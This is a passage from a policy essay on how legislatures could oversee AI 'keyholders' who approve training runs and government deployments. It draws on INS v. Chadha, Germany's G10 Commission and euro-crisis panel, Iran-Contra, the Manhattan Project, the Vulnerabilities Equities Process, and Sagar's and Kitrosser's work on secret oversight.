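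O'Keefe models advance legislative consent on Senate confirmation. Senators vet department heads but not clerks because vetting everyone would leave them little time for other business. If one AI system did nearly all the clerks' work, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of department head. Senators also judge a nominee's character without a statutory definition of good character, and O'Keefe thinks legislators could assess an AI system's behavior in gray areas the same way.

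### An AI office with party staff

Few members of Congress could evaluate such a request themselves. To advise them, O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO), modeled partly on the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on new technologies until it lost its funding. CAIRO would employ technical experts permanently. Like a congressional committee, it would have separate majority and minority staffs, plus some shared nonpartisan staff, so a senator who distrusts the other party's experts would have others to rely on. The majority would get more money, with protections for the minority.

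Some of CAIRO's employees would hold security clearances and use secure computers to assess classified requests. They might run their own tests, but they would rely heavily on tests by outside groups and the executive branch, so they would need to be able to recognize a bad test. Members of Congress could visit to try a prototype. O'Keefe does not want Congress to depend on the executive branch's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, because the executive branch would then both make the request and assess it.

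CAIRO would help more with technical ignorance than with gridlock, because Congress might still fail to vote on a system after experts had explained it. O'Keefe accepts that a polarized Congress might cripple the government's ability to modernize, but finds it hard to imagine an automated executive branch turning out well without much stronger oversight. O'Keefe notes that early Congresses controlled military spending down to soldiers' daily rations. But rations changed little from year to year, while an AI model that waits a year for a vote may be obsolete. O'Keefe suggests approving routine changes in advance, but this would help only after Congress had first voted on the system.

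### From government deployments to training runs

O'Keefe's proposal covers AI that the government deploys, whereas keyholders would also rule on training runs by private companies. Much of the proposal's structure would still apply. Congress could forbid training runs above a certain size, let developers request exceptions and attach conditions to each approval. Enforcement might be easier, since O'Keefe's proposal relies on penalties, while chips under the keyholder scheme would not run without the right signatures.

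Training a model is development, so if Congress copied the exception for development and testing, it would exempt the activity that keyholders are supposed to control. Without the exception, legislators would have to judge a model before it existed, based on a plan, a forecast and some results from smaller models. Two approvals might work better, one to train the model and another to use it.

O'Keefe's point about obedient officials is strongest for a model that a government is training for its own police or army. It gives legislators much less reason to vote on a company's next chatbot. They would need a different argument for that, such as the risk that the model helps people make weapons.

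Congress might also manage a handful of these statutes a year but not hundreds, so the threshold would have to cover only the very largest runs. Secrecy is harder to accommodate, because a statute needs the votes of both chambers. Congress could pass a short public law approving a request described in a classified annex, but many members would then be voting on a document they had not read. If the Constitution allowed it, letting a small cleared committee consent on behalf of the rest of Congress would be much simpler.

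### Why a committee cannot hold the veto

For half a century, Congress gave the executive broad powers but kept a legislative veto. Louis Fisher, in *The Legislative Veto*, explains that this let one chamber, both chambers or even a committee overrule an executive decision without passing another law. The first came in 1932, when President Herbert Hoover offered it in return for authority to reorganize the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026). By the early 1980s, hundreds of statutes contained legislative vetoes.

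Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States on a student visa in 1966 and stayed after it expired in 1972. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, finding that he was of good character and would suffer extreme hardship if deported. The House of Representatives then overruled the suspension for Chadha and five others "without debate or recorded vote", according to the opinion in *INS v. Chadha*.

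In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled for Chadha. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the majority that the House had altered the legal rights of people outside the legislature, and that Congress may do this only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Two weeks later, in a case about an independent agency, the Court also rejected a veto that required both chambers to agree. Congress therefore could not avoid the ruling by making the keyholders independent of the president.

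Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the House had acted like a court, deciding the rights of particular people without a court's rules or procedures. A committee that turned down one company's training run would be open to the same objection. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that Congress would now have to choose between writing hopelessly detailed laws and giving up its power to the executive. O'Keefe describes much the same dilemma for AI.

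Congress soon tried putting its members on a separate board. In 1986 it transferred Washington's two airports to a new authority and let a board of nine members of Congress veto the authority's decisions. Officially, they served as individuals representing airport users. The Supreme Court struck down the arrangement. Congress then allowed people from outside Congress to serve, chosen from lists that congressional leaders supplied, and limited the board to making recommendations and delaying decisions while Congress considered them. A federal appeals court struck down that version too, and Congress abolished the board in 1996.

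If a training run could not start without the signature of a member of Congress, or of someone Congress controlled, a court would probably strike down that veto, as the Supreme Court did with the one a board of members of Congress held over Washington's airports. The court might leave the rest of the statute in force, as courts have generally done since *Chadha*. The other keyholders would then keep their powers without the legislative check Congress had relied on when it granted them. Congress could guard against this by providing that the keyholders' authority ends if a court strikes down the veto.

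*Chadha* is still the law, but Postell (2026), a politics professor at Hillsdale College, argues that the Supreme Court should overrule it unless the Court revives the nondelegation doctrine, which limits how much lawmaking power Congress may give to the executive.

### What Congress can still do

Congress can still consent by statute, as O'Keefe proposes. Usually this means a joint resolution, which both chambers pass and the president signs. Congress can require a resolution approving an action before it proceeds, or let the action proceed unless a resolution disapproves it.

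Supporters of consent have good reason to insist on an approval rule, because presidents tend to veto resolutions that disapprove of their own plans. To override a veto when everyone votes, opponents need two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. Under an approval rule, 218 representatives or 51 senators can defeat the plan by voting no.

If Congress must consent in advance, a sensible request can fail because Congress is busy with something else. Congress can reduce this risk with a fast-track law, which may remove a resolution from a committee that fails to act on it, limit debate, and give the resolution priority on the floor. But fast-track laws often limit amendments, and O'Keefe wants Congress to amend the president's requests. Legislators would therefore have to settle most changes with the executive before the fast-track period began.

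Some lawyers think approval rules can be unconstitutional, and have argued this about the REINS Act, a bill that would stop major regulations from taking effect until Congress approved them. Either chamber could block a regulation by withholding its vote, which critics consider a form of legislative veto. Defenders say agencies would lose the power to issue major regulations and could only propose them. The Congressional Research Service thinks approval rules probably raise fewer concerns when they apply to true proposals. That favors O'Keefe's plan, because officials would have no authority to use AI in a Protected Use Case until Congress granted it. A president might still claim a constitutional right to deploy military AI without that approval. Presidents have made similar claims about notifying Congress of covert actions.

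A report-and-wait rule is milder than requiring consent, because officials only have to tell Congress what they intend to do and then wait a fixed period, such as 45 days, before doing it. The Supreme Court cited such rules with approval in *Chadha*. Chips could enforce the delay by blocking a job until day 46, but the job would then go ahead unless Congress passed a law to stop it.

Committees also have influence that no court would enforce. By one count, Congress enacted nearly 1,000 more legislative vetoes between the *Chadha* decision and the end of 2013. A 2026 spending law still requires approval from the House and Senate appropriations committees for certain charges within the government. Agencies have a reason to comply because they need money from these committees every year.

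Agencies sometimes ask committees or subcommittees for approval before moving certain funds from one purpose to another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions* (2005). Another of its reports, *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha*, attributes such practices more to pragmatic agreements between the branches than to the Supreme Court's doctrines.

Informal clearance could work well for an agency that trains its own models or holds a key, but it would have little influence over a company that does not depend on Congress for money. Congress could bind some companies by making the keyholders' approval a condition of federal contracts. It could also let the keyholders' authority expire every two years unless renewed. Legislators would then consent to the system as a whole rather than to each run, which would require much less work from them.

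### Germany's surveillance commission

Germany's parliament appoints a body, the G10 Commission, that can refuse an executive request. Article 10 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, protects the privacy of letters and telecommunications. A federal minister may order the intelligence services to intrude on that privacy under certain conditions, but the commission decides whether each measure is necessary and lawful.

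The Parliamentary Control Panel, a small group of legislators that oversees the intelligence services, appoints the commission for each electoral term after consulting the government, according to the Bundestag's *G 10 Commission*. Commission members need not sit in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. The Bundestag's *Parlamentarische Kontrollgremien* (2025) states that nobody may give the commission instructions.

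The G 10-Kommission (2026) adopted its current rules of procedure in March. Before a meeting, its staff inspect the agencies' files on the measures to be decided, and members can consult the files during the meeting. Officials from the intelligence services and the responsible ministries normally attend. The commission deliberates in secret and usually decides by simple majority, with a quorum of five members or deputies.

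The commission must make sure the authorities have had a hearing before it refuses a measure, but the rules do not provide for anyone to argue on behalf of the person under surveillance. Keyholders who heard only from developers would have the same problem.

One commission member is on duty to review urgent orders, normally for a week at a time. The whole commission then examines any confirmed order at its next regular meeting. This is a practical answer to the complaint that consent takes too long, but it leaves the first decision to one person.

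The commission can also order an immediate end to surveillance that it considers unlawful or unnecessary, but the Berlin think tank interface concluded that "grave institutional deficits" and gaps in the law prevented the commission from doing its job properly. In 2016, the commission shared a secretariat of 13 people with the Parliamentary Control Panel, according to *Oversight framework of intelligence services*. Its power to refuse surveillance also did not guarantee it access to evidence. The commission complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the government would not let it see lists of search terms that Germany's foreign intelligence service had filtered out of material from the US National Security Agency.

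The commission may soon disappear under a reform described in the German Federal Government's *Intelligence services legislation to be reformed*. An Independent Oversight Council would take over its responsibilities, follow a court-like procedure and approve particularly intrusive measures in advance. *Germany's Emerging Intelligence Governance Paradigm* (2026) reports that by August 25, 2026, the cabinet had approved the bill and sent it to the Bundesrat, which represents the German states.

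### Nine members for a euro crisis

German judges are stricter when a small group votes in place of parliament. During the euro crisis, eurozone countries created a rescue fund, and Germany agreed to guarantee up to about €211 billion. Under a law of October 2011, Germany's representative could not vote for a major rescue decision unless the Bundestag had approved it. In urgent or confidential cases, however, nine members of the budget committee would decide on behalf of all 620 members of the Bundestag.

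The law presumed that three kinds of emergency measure were urgent or confidential: precautionary credit, loans to rescue banks, and purchases of government bonds on the secondary market, where investors resell them. The panel could reject that presumption by majority vote, but the other 611 members had no effective way to take a case back from it.

The Bundestag elected the panel on October 26. The next day, two excluded members asked the Federal Constitutional Court to intervene, and the court suspended the panel's powers that day. The Bundestag defended the law by arguing that panic could spread between countries within days or even hours. The government, which joined the case on the Bundestag's side, said that Italian bond yields had once risen by almost one percent in a day. It also doubted that the 41-member budget committee could keep a secret, let alone the full chamber.

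The Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 28 February 2012* (2012) that parliament represents the people through all its members, who have equal rights to debate, be informed and vote. Parliament may let a smaller body decide in their place only to protect something else of constitutional importance, and may exclude members no more than is absolutely necessary.

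Urgency did not justify the panel, because rescue measures needed much preparation anyway and the budget committee could meet at short notice with a quorum of 21. The panel, unlike the committee, had no substitutes, so a few absences might have left it unable to act.

The judges thought the Bundestag's existing rules for protecting confidential documents were usually enough, but those rules might fail when even the fact that legislators were meeting had to stay secret. Secrecy therefore justified using a very small panel only for bond purchases on the secondary market, where news of a planned purchase could defeat it. It did not justify one for precautionary credit or bank rescues, which required steps that the public would normally hear about anyway.

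The court therefore unanimously limited the panel to secondary-market bond purchases. It also required the panel's seats to reflect the strength of each party group. The Bundestag had given the largest group, the Christian Democrats, three seats instead of the four they were due, and the small Free Democratic Party two instead of one. Once the reasons for secrecy no longer applied, the government would have to tell the whole Bundestag, without being asked, that the panel had dealt with a matter and why.

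The G10 Commission avoids this difficulty because it reviews ministers' surveillance orders and does not cast votes that belong to other members of parliament. The 2012 judgment also relied heavily on parliament's control of the budget, so it would not automatically govern a German law on AI compute. The judgment's test is still useful for deciding when a small panel should consent on behalf of the whole parliament.

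A company planning a months-long training run would struggle to show that a larger committee could not meet in time. That committee could review the company's trade secrets and test results under ordinary confidentiality rules. A small panel would be easier to defend if a government wanted computing power to find and fix a flaw in widely used software, because attackers might start looking for the flaw just from learning that a meeting was taking place. The rest of parliament would be entitled to hear about the repair once it was finished.

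## Two cases against relying on legislators: executive control and public disclosure

Notification and consent both rely on a few legislators who meet in private. Some critics think these legislators learn too much, and would leave secret decisions to the president or expert officials. Others think the public should be told more, because voters must otherwise trust the overseers as blindly as they trusted the officials.

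### The Iran-Contra dissenters

In November 1987, two congressional committees reported on the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan's staff secretly sold arms to Iran and sent some of the proceeds to Nicaraguan rebels. The majority blamed "the failure of individuals to observe the law", according to an excerpt in a White House memo, *Declassification of Report* (Rau, 1987). All six Republicans on the House committee and two of the five on the Senate committee dissented, the Los Angeles Times reported in *GOP Minority Concedes Reagan Erred*.

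In their dissent, *Minority Report*, Cheney, Broomfield and colleagues agreed that Reagan had made mistakes. But they thought many of them came from a long struggle in which Congress had claimed too much control over foreign policy.

The dissenters argued that Congress is good at debating general rules because it has many members from different districts. Foreign policy, they said, consists mostly of individual cases that need quick and sometimes secret decisions. Alexander Hamilton had argued in the *Federalist* that a single executive was better at making such decisions, and that it was easier to hold one person responsible than a group. The dissenters concluded that giving these decisions to Congress would be less democratic, because voters could not blame anyone in particular for a mistake.

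They then cited historical precedents. A House subcommittee had listed 199 American military actions abroad without a declaration of war, and the dissenters counted 118 that had no prior approval from Congress. Early presidents also sent secret agents abroad without asking Congress about particular missions. James Madison's administration sent Joel Poinsett to South America in 1810 as an agent for commerce, and he ended up leading a division of the Chilean army.

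One of their examples supports the opposite view. In 1776, Benjamin Franklin and Robert Morris learned that France would lend the revolutionaries money for arms, and decided to keep this from the Continental Congress. Both men belonged to a committee of that Congress, which had no separate executive, so they were a few legislators keeping a secret from their colleagues. That is closer to the Gang of Eight than to presidential control.

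The legal part of the argument relies on a 1936 Supreme Court opinion that called the president the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. The dissenters accepted that Congress could refuse to pay for covert operations, or pay for them one at a time. But they thought that once Congress set up a general fund, it could not make the president give up a constitutional power in return for the money. Congress therefore could not insist on approving each operation in advance, which would amount to a legislative veto.

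They also rejected a rule requiring notice within 48 hours in every case. During the Iran hostage crisis, Carter waited about three months to tell Congress about a plan to smuggle six Americans out of the Canadian embassy in Tehran, because Canada had made silence a condition of its help. A strict 48-hour rule would have forced Carter to break the law or abandon the plan.

The dissenters did set some limits. They wrote that a general fear of leaks could not justify withholding notice, because a president could cite it for every operation. They even thought Reagan had abused the power to withhold notice of the arms sales. Their remedy was political. Congress would eventually find out, and could then punish the president through investigations and its control of funding. But as they wrote in their own report, news of the arms sales first came out in a Lebanese weekly. A president who expects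 to keep a secret permanently has little reason to fear that punishment.

Kitrosser (2008), in *Congressional Oversight of National Security Activities*, disputes the constitutional argument, arguing that a president may be good at keeping secrets without having a right to keep them from Congress. Kitrosser points out that the *Federalist* essays praising a single executive's secrecy also say the public can more easily discover a single executive's misconduct. The Constitution explicitly mentions secrecy only once, to let each chamber of Congress leave sensitive matters out of its published journal. On Kitrosser's reading, presidents may act in secret, but only within laws that Congress debates openly and can change.

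Even the dissenters accepted that in domestic matters, where presidents need a statute to act at all, Congress may require officials to report and wait before acting. A company's training run in Texas would be a domestic matter, but a Pentagon run to train a model for use against a foreign military might not be.

### Speed, secrecy and expertise

The practical arguments for executive control do not depend on the Constitution, so they could equally support a board of AI experts. Officials can decide quickly because they do not have to assemble a committee or wait for a vote. Speed matters most when someone needs to stop an AI system, such as one attacking a hospital network. A rule could let an official on duty withdraw permission at once and explain later, while still requiring more people to approve a new training run.

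A secret is easier to keep when fewer people know it. The Iran-Contra dissenters wanted to merge the two intelligence committees into one, with a small nonpartisan staff. For extremely sensitive operations, they would have let the president tell only the four party leaders in Congress. How much these changes would help depends on whether legislators are the ones who leak.

The case from expertise is more complicated because secret decisions require more than one kind of knowledge. An engineer may know whether a model's safeguards work, but not whether delaying the model would help a foreign rival or upset an ally. *Secrets and Leaks* (Sagar 2013) raises this difficulty about judges and independent experts who might settle disputes between Congress and the president over classified information. They would need to know whether a president was hiding wrongdoing or keeping a delicate diplomatic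 plan from a legislator who might disclose it, and people outside government rarely have that knowledge.

Officials have more information than legislators, but they also have more reason to approve their own plans. A board of outside experts would be less compromised than the officials, but also less well informed.

### Eight legislators and an atomic bomb

In 1944, Congress authorized $800 million for the Manhattan Project, which was building the atomic bomb. An innocuous clause concealed the purpose from all but eight legislators, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said after the war that congressional leaders had helped hide the money in spending bills. The leaders told other members that the money was for the war effort and should not be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day FDR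 approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

By February 1945 some members of Congress were losing patience, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson wrote in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). He said the project employed 120,000 people, so legislators were hearing about it from constituents and also hearing rumors of waste and expensive housing. The War Department had already refused to let a committee led by Senator Harry Truman visit the plant at Pasco, Washington.

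That month, Patterson asked a House subcommittee in closed session to let the department transfer more money to the project. He told members that it had cost $1.2 billion so far, that the president had ordered it and that it was most important to winning the war. He declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee raised no objection.

Representative Engel, who sat on a different appropriations subcommittee, threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson and Groves went to see him. Patterson said that he himself did not know the nature of the project, and that highly qualified scientists and the country's most capable industrial companies were behind it. He later recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, which he believed would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested that congressional leaders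 choose two senators and two representatives "of outstanding discretion and reliability" to visit the main plants.

Congress could therefore ask whether the War Department was paying too much for roads, but hardly any of its members could ask whether the United States should build an atomic bomb. Supporters of executive control can fairly reply that the country was at war and that an open debate would have alerted its enemies. But keeping Congress uninformed did not stop the Soviet Union from learning about the bomb, because Soviet spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs worked inside the project.

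Engel got an answer because the War Department needed money and the House was about to debate the bill. Legislators would have similar influence over keyholders only if the keyholders had to return to the legislature regularly for their own budget.

### Officials and unpatched software

When a government agency discovers an unknown flaw in widely used software, it can tell the maker, which can then fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying or sabotage. Telling the maker can mean giving up a useful capability. Unpatched flaws helped intelligence agencies sabotage Iran's nuclear program, according to The Washington Times (2017). But Microsoft flaws that the National Security Agency (NSA) had kept secret leaked online, and attackers used them in WannaCry, ransomware that crippled computers in more than 150 countries and disrupted Britain's National Health Service.

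American officials make this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Its charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favors disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable" and overriding interest in using the flaw. A board of officials from many agencies weighs the competing interests, and the NSA runs its secretariat and keeps the records, according to JD Supra's *White House Announces Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process*. If the officials withhold a flaw, they must reconsider a year later.

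Congress does not take part in these decisions. Its intelligence committees receive a classified annual report on how many flaws agencies submitted for review, how many they excluded, and how many the government disclosed, as Zetter explains in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The law also requires an unclassified appendix with a few totals. Senator Ron Wyden published the fiscal 2023 appendix as the Biden administration was ending.

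In fiscal year 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Ten of them were reconsiderations from earlier years, so the duty to reconsider seems to have had some effect. The appendix lists the number of disclosed flaws since patched as "unknown".

The appendix also omits the number of flaws that the government kept. Officials disclosed most of the flaws they reviewed that year if they reviewed 50, but kept most of them if they reviewed 500. The committees can tell which number is closer to the truth, but someone would have to examine individual cases to judge whether officials kept the right flaws.

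The process has strengths as a model for AI keyholders because it starts from a stated preference, brings several agencies into the argument and requires a second review. But everyone on the board works for the executive branch, and the agency that keeps the records also uses the flaws. Hospitals hit by WannaCry had no representative of their own. The charter also applies only when the government learns of a flaw, so the board cannot consider one that a company's AI model finds and the company does not report to the government.

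### Who can check a secret overseer?

The political theorist Rahul Sagar accepts much of the case for executive secrecy. In his 2013 book, *Secrets and Leaks*, he asks how citizens can know that officials are not using secrecy to hide wrongdoing. A Harvard class exercise, *Congressional Hearing* (Bruno, 2014), summarizes his tests for oversight: it must protect against abuse, be credible as an independent check and be legitimate.

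Sagar doubts that legislators can pass the first test because they depend on the executive for information. The Claremont Review of Books quotes him describing the executive's "stranglehold" on what they learn. Congress does better once somebody else has revealed a problem and it can investigate in public.

Congress could let an independent panel of a few judges or experts decide when the president must share a secret with legislators, but the panel would have its own problems. Sagar argues that weighing the risk of a leak against the value of wider debate is partly a political judgment, so two honest panelists could disagree about the same document. Political groups would also try to make the panel serve their interests, because so much would depend on its decisions.

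Citizens would have trouble telling an honest secret panel from a captured one. To protect the secrets, the panel would examine the evidence behind closed doors and hear from only one side, so both kinds of panel could issue the same announcement. Appointing another secret panel to inspect the first would leave citizens with the same question about the second.

Sagar thought events soon confirmed this. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, revealed some of the agency's surveillance programs, and people learned that a secret court had approved them. The court's approval did not reassure the critics, many of whom began to question the court itself.

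Secret overseers may still be useful, because a committee might stop an abuse even if nobody outside could confirm that it had. Party rivalry also gives voters some indirect evidence. If Democrats and Republicans who agree on little else both approve a program after reading the same files, the program is less likely to be a plot by either party. But their agreement doesn't help voters when both parties share the blame or want the same thing. For example, both might be lenient about a risky training run because they want American AI companies to stay ahead of China's.

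### Leaks as a last resort

According to a synopsis published by Powell's, Sagar regards unauthorized disclosure as the only credible check on the executive, because legislators and judges depend on what the executive shows them. He wants the public to tolerate such disclosures but treat them skeptically. Leakers are unelected and may misjudge the harm they cause. For these reasons, Sagar warns against giving them greater legal protection, as Manosevitz notes in *Secrets and Leaks*, a review in the CIA's journal.

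Sagar therefore sets conditions for a justified leak. Shafer (2014), in *Live and Let Leak*, applied them to Snowden. Snowden easily met the requirement for solid evidence because he had copied hundreds of thousands of documents. But Shafer thought Snowden failed to meet the requirement to expose wrongdoing or an abuse of power, because the president, the responsible members of Congress and the secret court had all approved the surveillance.

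On that reasoning, secret approval can make a leak harder to justify even when the public would have objected to the program. If a few cleared legislators had approved a dangerous training run, an engineer would find it harder to justify exposing it. The legislators' approval would also protect the keyholders from criticism, whether or not the legislators had understood the run.

AI also makes a bad leak more dangerous. A leaker who wants to show that keyholders ignored a warning might release the hazardous test results that prompted it. Nobody can take those results back once people have copied them, which is a good reason to give potential leakers another way to raise their concerns.

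### Inspectors general and protected complaints

An inspector general works inside an agency, auditing its spending and investigating misconduct. Congress established inspectors general across much of the federal government in 1978 and made the CIA's inspector general a statutory position in 1989. They report to both Congress and the head of their agency. Unlike legislators, they have full-time investigators who can question employees and read files on site.

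The independence of inspectors general has limits. The CIA's director may stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, though the director must explain why to the intelligence committees within seven days. The president can also remove inspectors general.

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 connects inspectors general to Congress. An intelligence employee or contractor with an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law, takes it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the complaint doesn't reach the committees this way, the employee may approach them directly, after telling the inspector general and following the agency's security instructions.

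This channel nearly failed in 2019. An inspector general judged a complaint about President Donald Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence did not forward it within seven days. Congress received the complaint only after the inspector general had told the committees it existed and a public dispute had followed. Trump removed the inspector general the next year.

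The procedure would suit AI keyholders in one important respect, because it lets someone report a dangerous decision without publishing dangerous material. But the 1998 law covers people who work for the intelligence agencies, so Congress would need to extend something like it to the keyholders' staff and to engineers at AI companies. Congress would also need to provide a secure way to deliver evidence and to protect complainants from retaliation, since a right to complain is of little use to someone who expects to lose their job.

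Sagar's question also applies to inspectors general, because citizens can't see most of their classified work. Inspectors general are still useful to legislators, who otherwise have to rely on the officials they are supposed to check.

### Kitrosser's widening circle

Kitrosser is more hopeful than Sagar about Congress. Her article calls sharing secrets with a small group an "information funnel". She argues that this is a reasonable compromise, but that Congress has paid too little attention to what should happen after the first briefing.

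Her main example is the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance, which the *New York Times* revealed in December 2005. Officials later argued that the few congressional leaders they had briefed could have objected. Kitrosser replies that people who are forbidden to consult their staff or colleagues have little chance of understanding a complicated program, let alone changing it.

She would therefore allow the information to spread in stages. A small group might hear it first and then vote on whether to inform a larger one, which could vote to inform the whole chamber or the public. Each group should be large and capable enough to act on what it learns, but small enough to make leaks unlikely. Cleared staff would normally attend. If the executive wanted to exclude them, it would have to explain why in writing and negotiate terms with the legislators.

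The Senate already has a procedure for the last stage. If its intelligence committee votes to publish a secret, the committee must notify the Senate's party leaders and then the president, who has five days to object personally in writing. If the president objects, the committee or the two leaders acting jointly can refer the matter to the full Senate. Senators debate it in a closed session, then vote in public without revealing the secret. The House has a similar rule.

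When Kitrosser wrote, neither committee had used its procedure. The House committee first used it in 2018, when its Republican majority published a memo criticizing the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. This showed that the procedure could work and that a majority could use it to publish its own side of an argument.

Making publication easier would not necessarily tell the public more. Kitrosser warns that the executive might share less with a committee that could overrule the president by itself. She would rather give legislators reason to worry that ignoring a warning would later be discovered. Members would acknowledge each briefing in writing and could record their response. These records would stay secret at first, but would normally become public after perhaps five to ten years unless someone showed good reason to withhold them.

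This partly answers Sagar, because citizens could eventually compare what overseers knew with what they did. It would most restrain officials and legislators who care about their reputations and expect to be in public life when the records come out. It would do less to restrain a president in a final term or a keyholder close to retirement.

Kitrosser also recognizes that voters may not reward legislators for demanding openness. In a January 2002 poll she cites, more than 90 percent of respondents wanted to keep or strengthen laws giving the public access to environmental information. But when pollsters asked about removing information to protect homeland security, 67 percent approved.

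### Publishing a decision without its dangerous details

Hazardous AI information does not always rule out publicity. The fact that keyholders made a decision, and their reasons for it, are often much safer to publish than the technical details in the record.

| Part of the record | Example | When keyholders might publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | They approved a training run by four votes to one | Immediately |
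| Reasons | Four found the safeguards against cyberattacks adequate; one thought the tests too easy | A summary immediately, the full reasons in five to ten years |
| Technical content | Test questions, transcripts and unpatched flaws | Once they are no longer dangerous, if ever |

The US government has drawn these distinctions before. Knowing that it disclosed 39 software flaws in a year does not help anyone exploit the flaws it kept secret. After the atomic bombings in 1945, the government released an official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (Smyth), which named the people who had directed the bomb project and described how they organized it. Smyth also reports that, because of wartime secrecy, officials had often left plutonium, and even the bomb, out of their written records entirely. If keyholders do the same, their records may contain little worth publishing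 later.

Sometimes it is dangerous to reveal that a decision was made, as with an emergency job to repair a software flaw. Keyholders could delay the announcement until the repair is finished. Totals can also reveal too much when the numbers are small. If only three companies can afford the largest runs and the keyholders report one refusal, competitors may soon work out whose run it was. That might embarrass the company, but embarrassment is a weaker reason for secrecy than a risk to public safety.

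Critics disagree most about the value of having officials give reasons for secrecy. Kitrosser complains that the Bush administration never convincingly explained why revealing even the existence of its surveillance program would help terrorists. According to Manosevitz, Sagar puts little faith in making officials give such explanations. Manosevitz adds that officials could hardly explain themselves in public without compromising the details. Both worries apply to AI. The explanation "We refused this run because of a biological risk" reveals so little that outsiders have almost nothing to evaluate. Each added detail would make the explanation easier to check but might also help an attacker.

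Fixed publication dates suit the technical content poorly. A software flaw may become harmless once everyone has installed the patch, but instructions for making a pathogen could still be dangerous in fifty years. Kitrosser's proposal allows exceptions, so the reasons for a decision could come out on schedule while the instructions stayed secret.

Keyholders could also make later disclosures easier to trust. On the day of a decision, they could publish separate hashes of the fact of the decision, the reasons for it and its technical content, adding a long random number to each part before hashing so that nobody could identify a short text by guessing. When they released the reasons and the matching random number years later, anyone could confirm that the text was the original, and the technical content could stay sealed.

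A matching hash would prove that nobody had rewritten the reasons, but not that they were honest or that the safeguards had worked. To check either, someone outside the keyholders' group would have to read and understand the sealed evidence.

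## Do overseers learn enough to judge?

Legislators who oversee a secret program usually learn about it from the people who run it. If those people choose which facts to share and the legislators may not consult anyone else, a briefing can satisfy the law without enabling the legislators to tell a sound program from a bad one. Congress had this problem with two programs begun after the September 11, 2001 attacks. A committee eventually learned much more about one of them by reading the agency's own files.

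### The surveillance briefings

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some communications without the warrants that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) normally required. Phone and internet companies gave the agency the contents of international calls and emails that it linked to al-Qaeda. They also gave it bulk metadata, such as records of who had called whom, according to a draft report by the NSA's Inspector General (*NSA IG Report*).

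Three weeks later, White House officials and the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed the Gang of Four, the leaders of the two intelligence committees. *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a joint review by several agencies' inspectors general, counted about 49 briefings for members and staff by January 2007. Only 17, roughly one every three months, took place before the *New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005.

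A list that the government declassified in May 2006 gives slightly different figures. It shows 30 briefings by then, half of them in the five months after the program became public, according to USA Today's *Congress told 30 times about NSA programs* (2006). Thirty-one members had attended at least one.

Officials barred Representative Jane Harman, who became the House committee's senior Democrat in 2003, from discussing the program even with the committee's other members or its staff. In an account quoted in emptywheel's blog post *Jane Harman v. Jello Jay* (2008), Harman recalled officials' assurances that the program was legal and that the most senior people at the Justice Department reviewed it every 45 to 60 days.

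Those assurances were weaker than they sounded. The inspectors general found that the White House had let so few Justice Department officials know about the program that the department initially could not adequately review its legality. When more lawyers gained access, they found what they considered serious factual and legal flaws in the original analysis. Harman had no lawyer who could have looked for such flaws.

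On July 17, 2003, after another briefing, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, wrote a letter by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney. He said he was "neither a technician or an attorney" and, because he could not consult staff or counsel, felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". The briefing had reminded him of TIA, a Pentagon data-mining project that many senators opposed. He kept a sealed copy of the letter in the committee's secure offices.

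The next day the Senate voted unanimously to block money for TIA, as emptywheel notes. Very few of the senators could have known that the NSA was already collecting phone and internet records in bulk. Harman had attended the same briefing as Rockefeller, but did not mention data mining in the later account. The two experienced legislators seem to have left the briefing with different ideas of what they had heard, and neither had an aide to check with.

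### When silence counted as support

The people at these meetings later disagreed about what had happened. Rockefeller's staff told UPI (2005) that he first heard of the program on the day he wrote the letter, but the government's list shows him at a briefing that January. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, said he was "puzzled" by the letter, according to The Washington Times (2005). In an interview excerpted in The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'*, Cheney dismissed the letter as self-protection and insisted that "nobody objected". Hayden told the inspectors general that no legislator had ever suggested stopping the program.

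Hayden may well have been right about that. In his letter, Rockefeller said he could not tell whether the NSA should stop, and he did not ask it to.

Officials nevertheless relied on the legislators' apparent support. By March 2004 Justice Department lawyers had concluded that FISA prohibited the bulk collection of internet metadata, and the president's order was about to go out without the attorney general's signature. On March 10 the White House called in the Gang of Eight. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later testified that the group had recommended continuing the program. Rockefeller called this account "untruthful". Nancy Pelosi, then the House Democratic leader, agreed that most of those present had supported it but said she had not.

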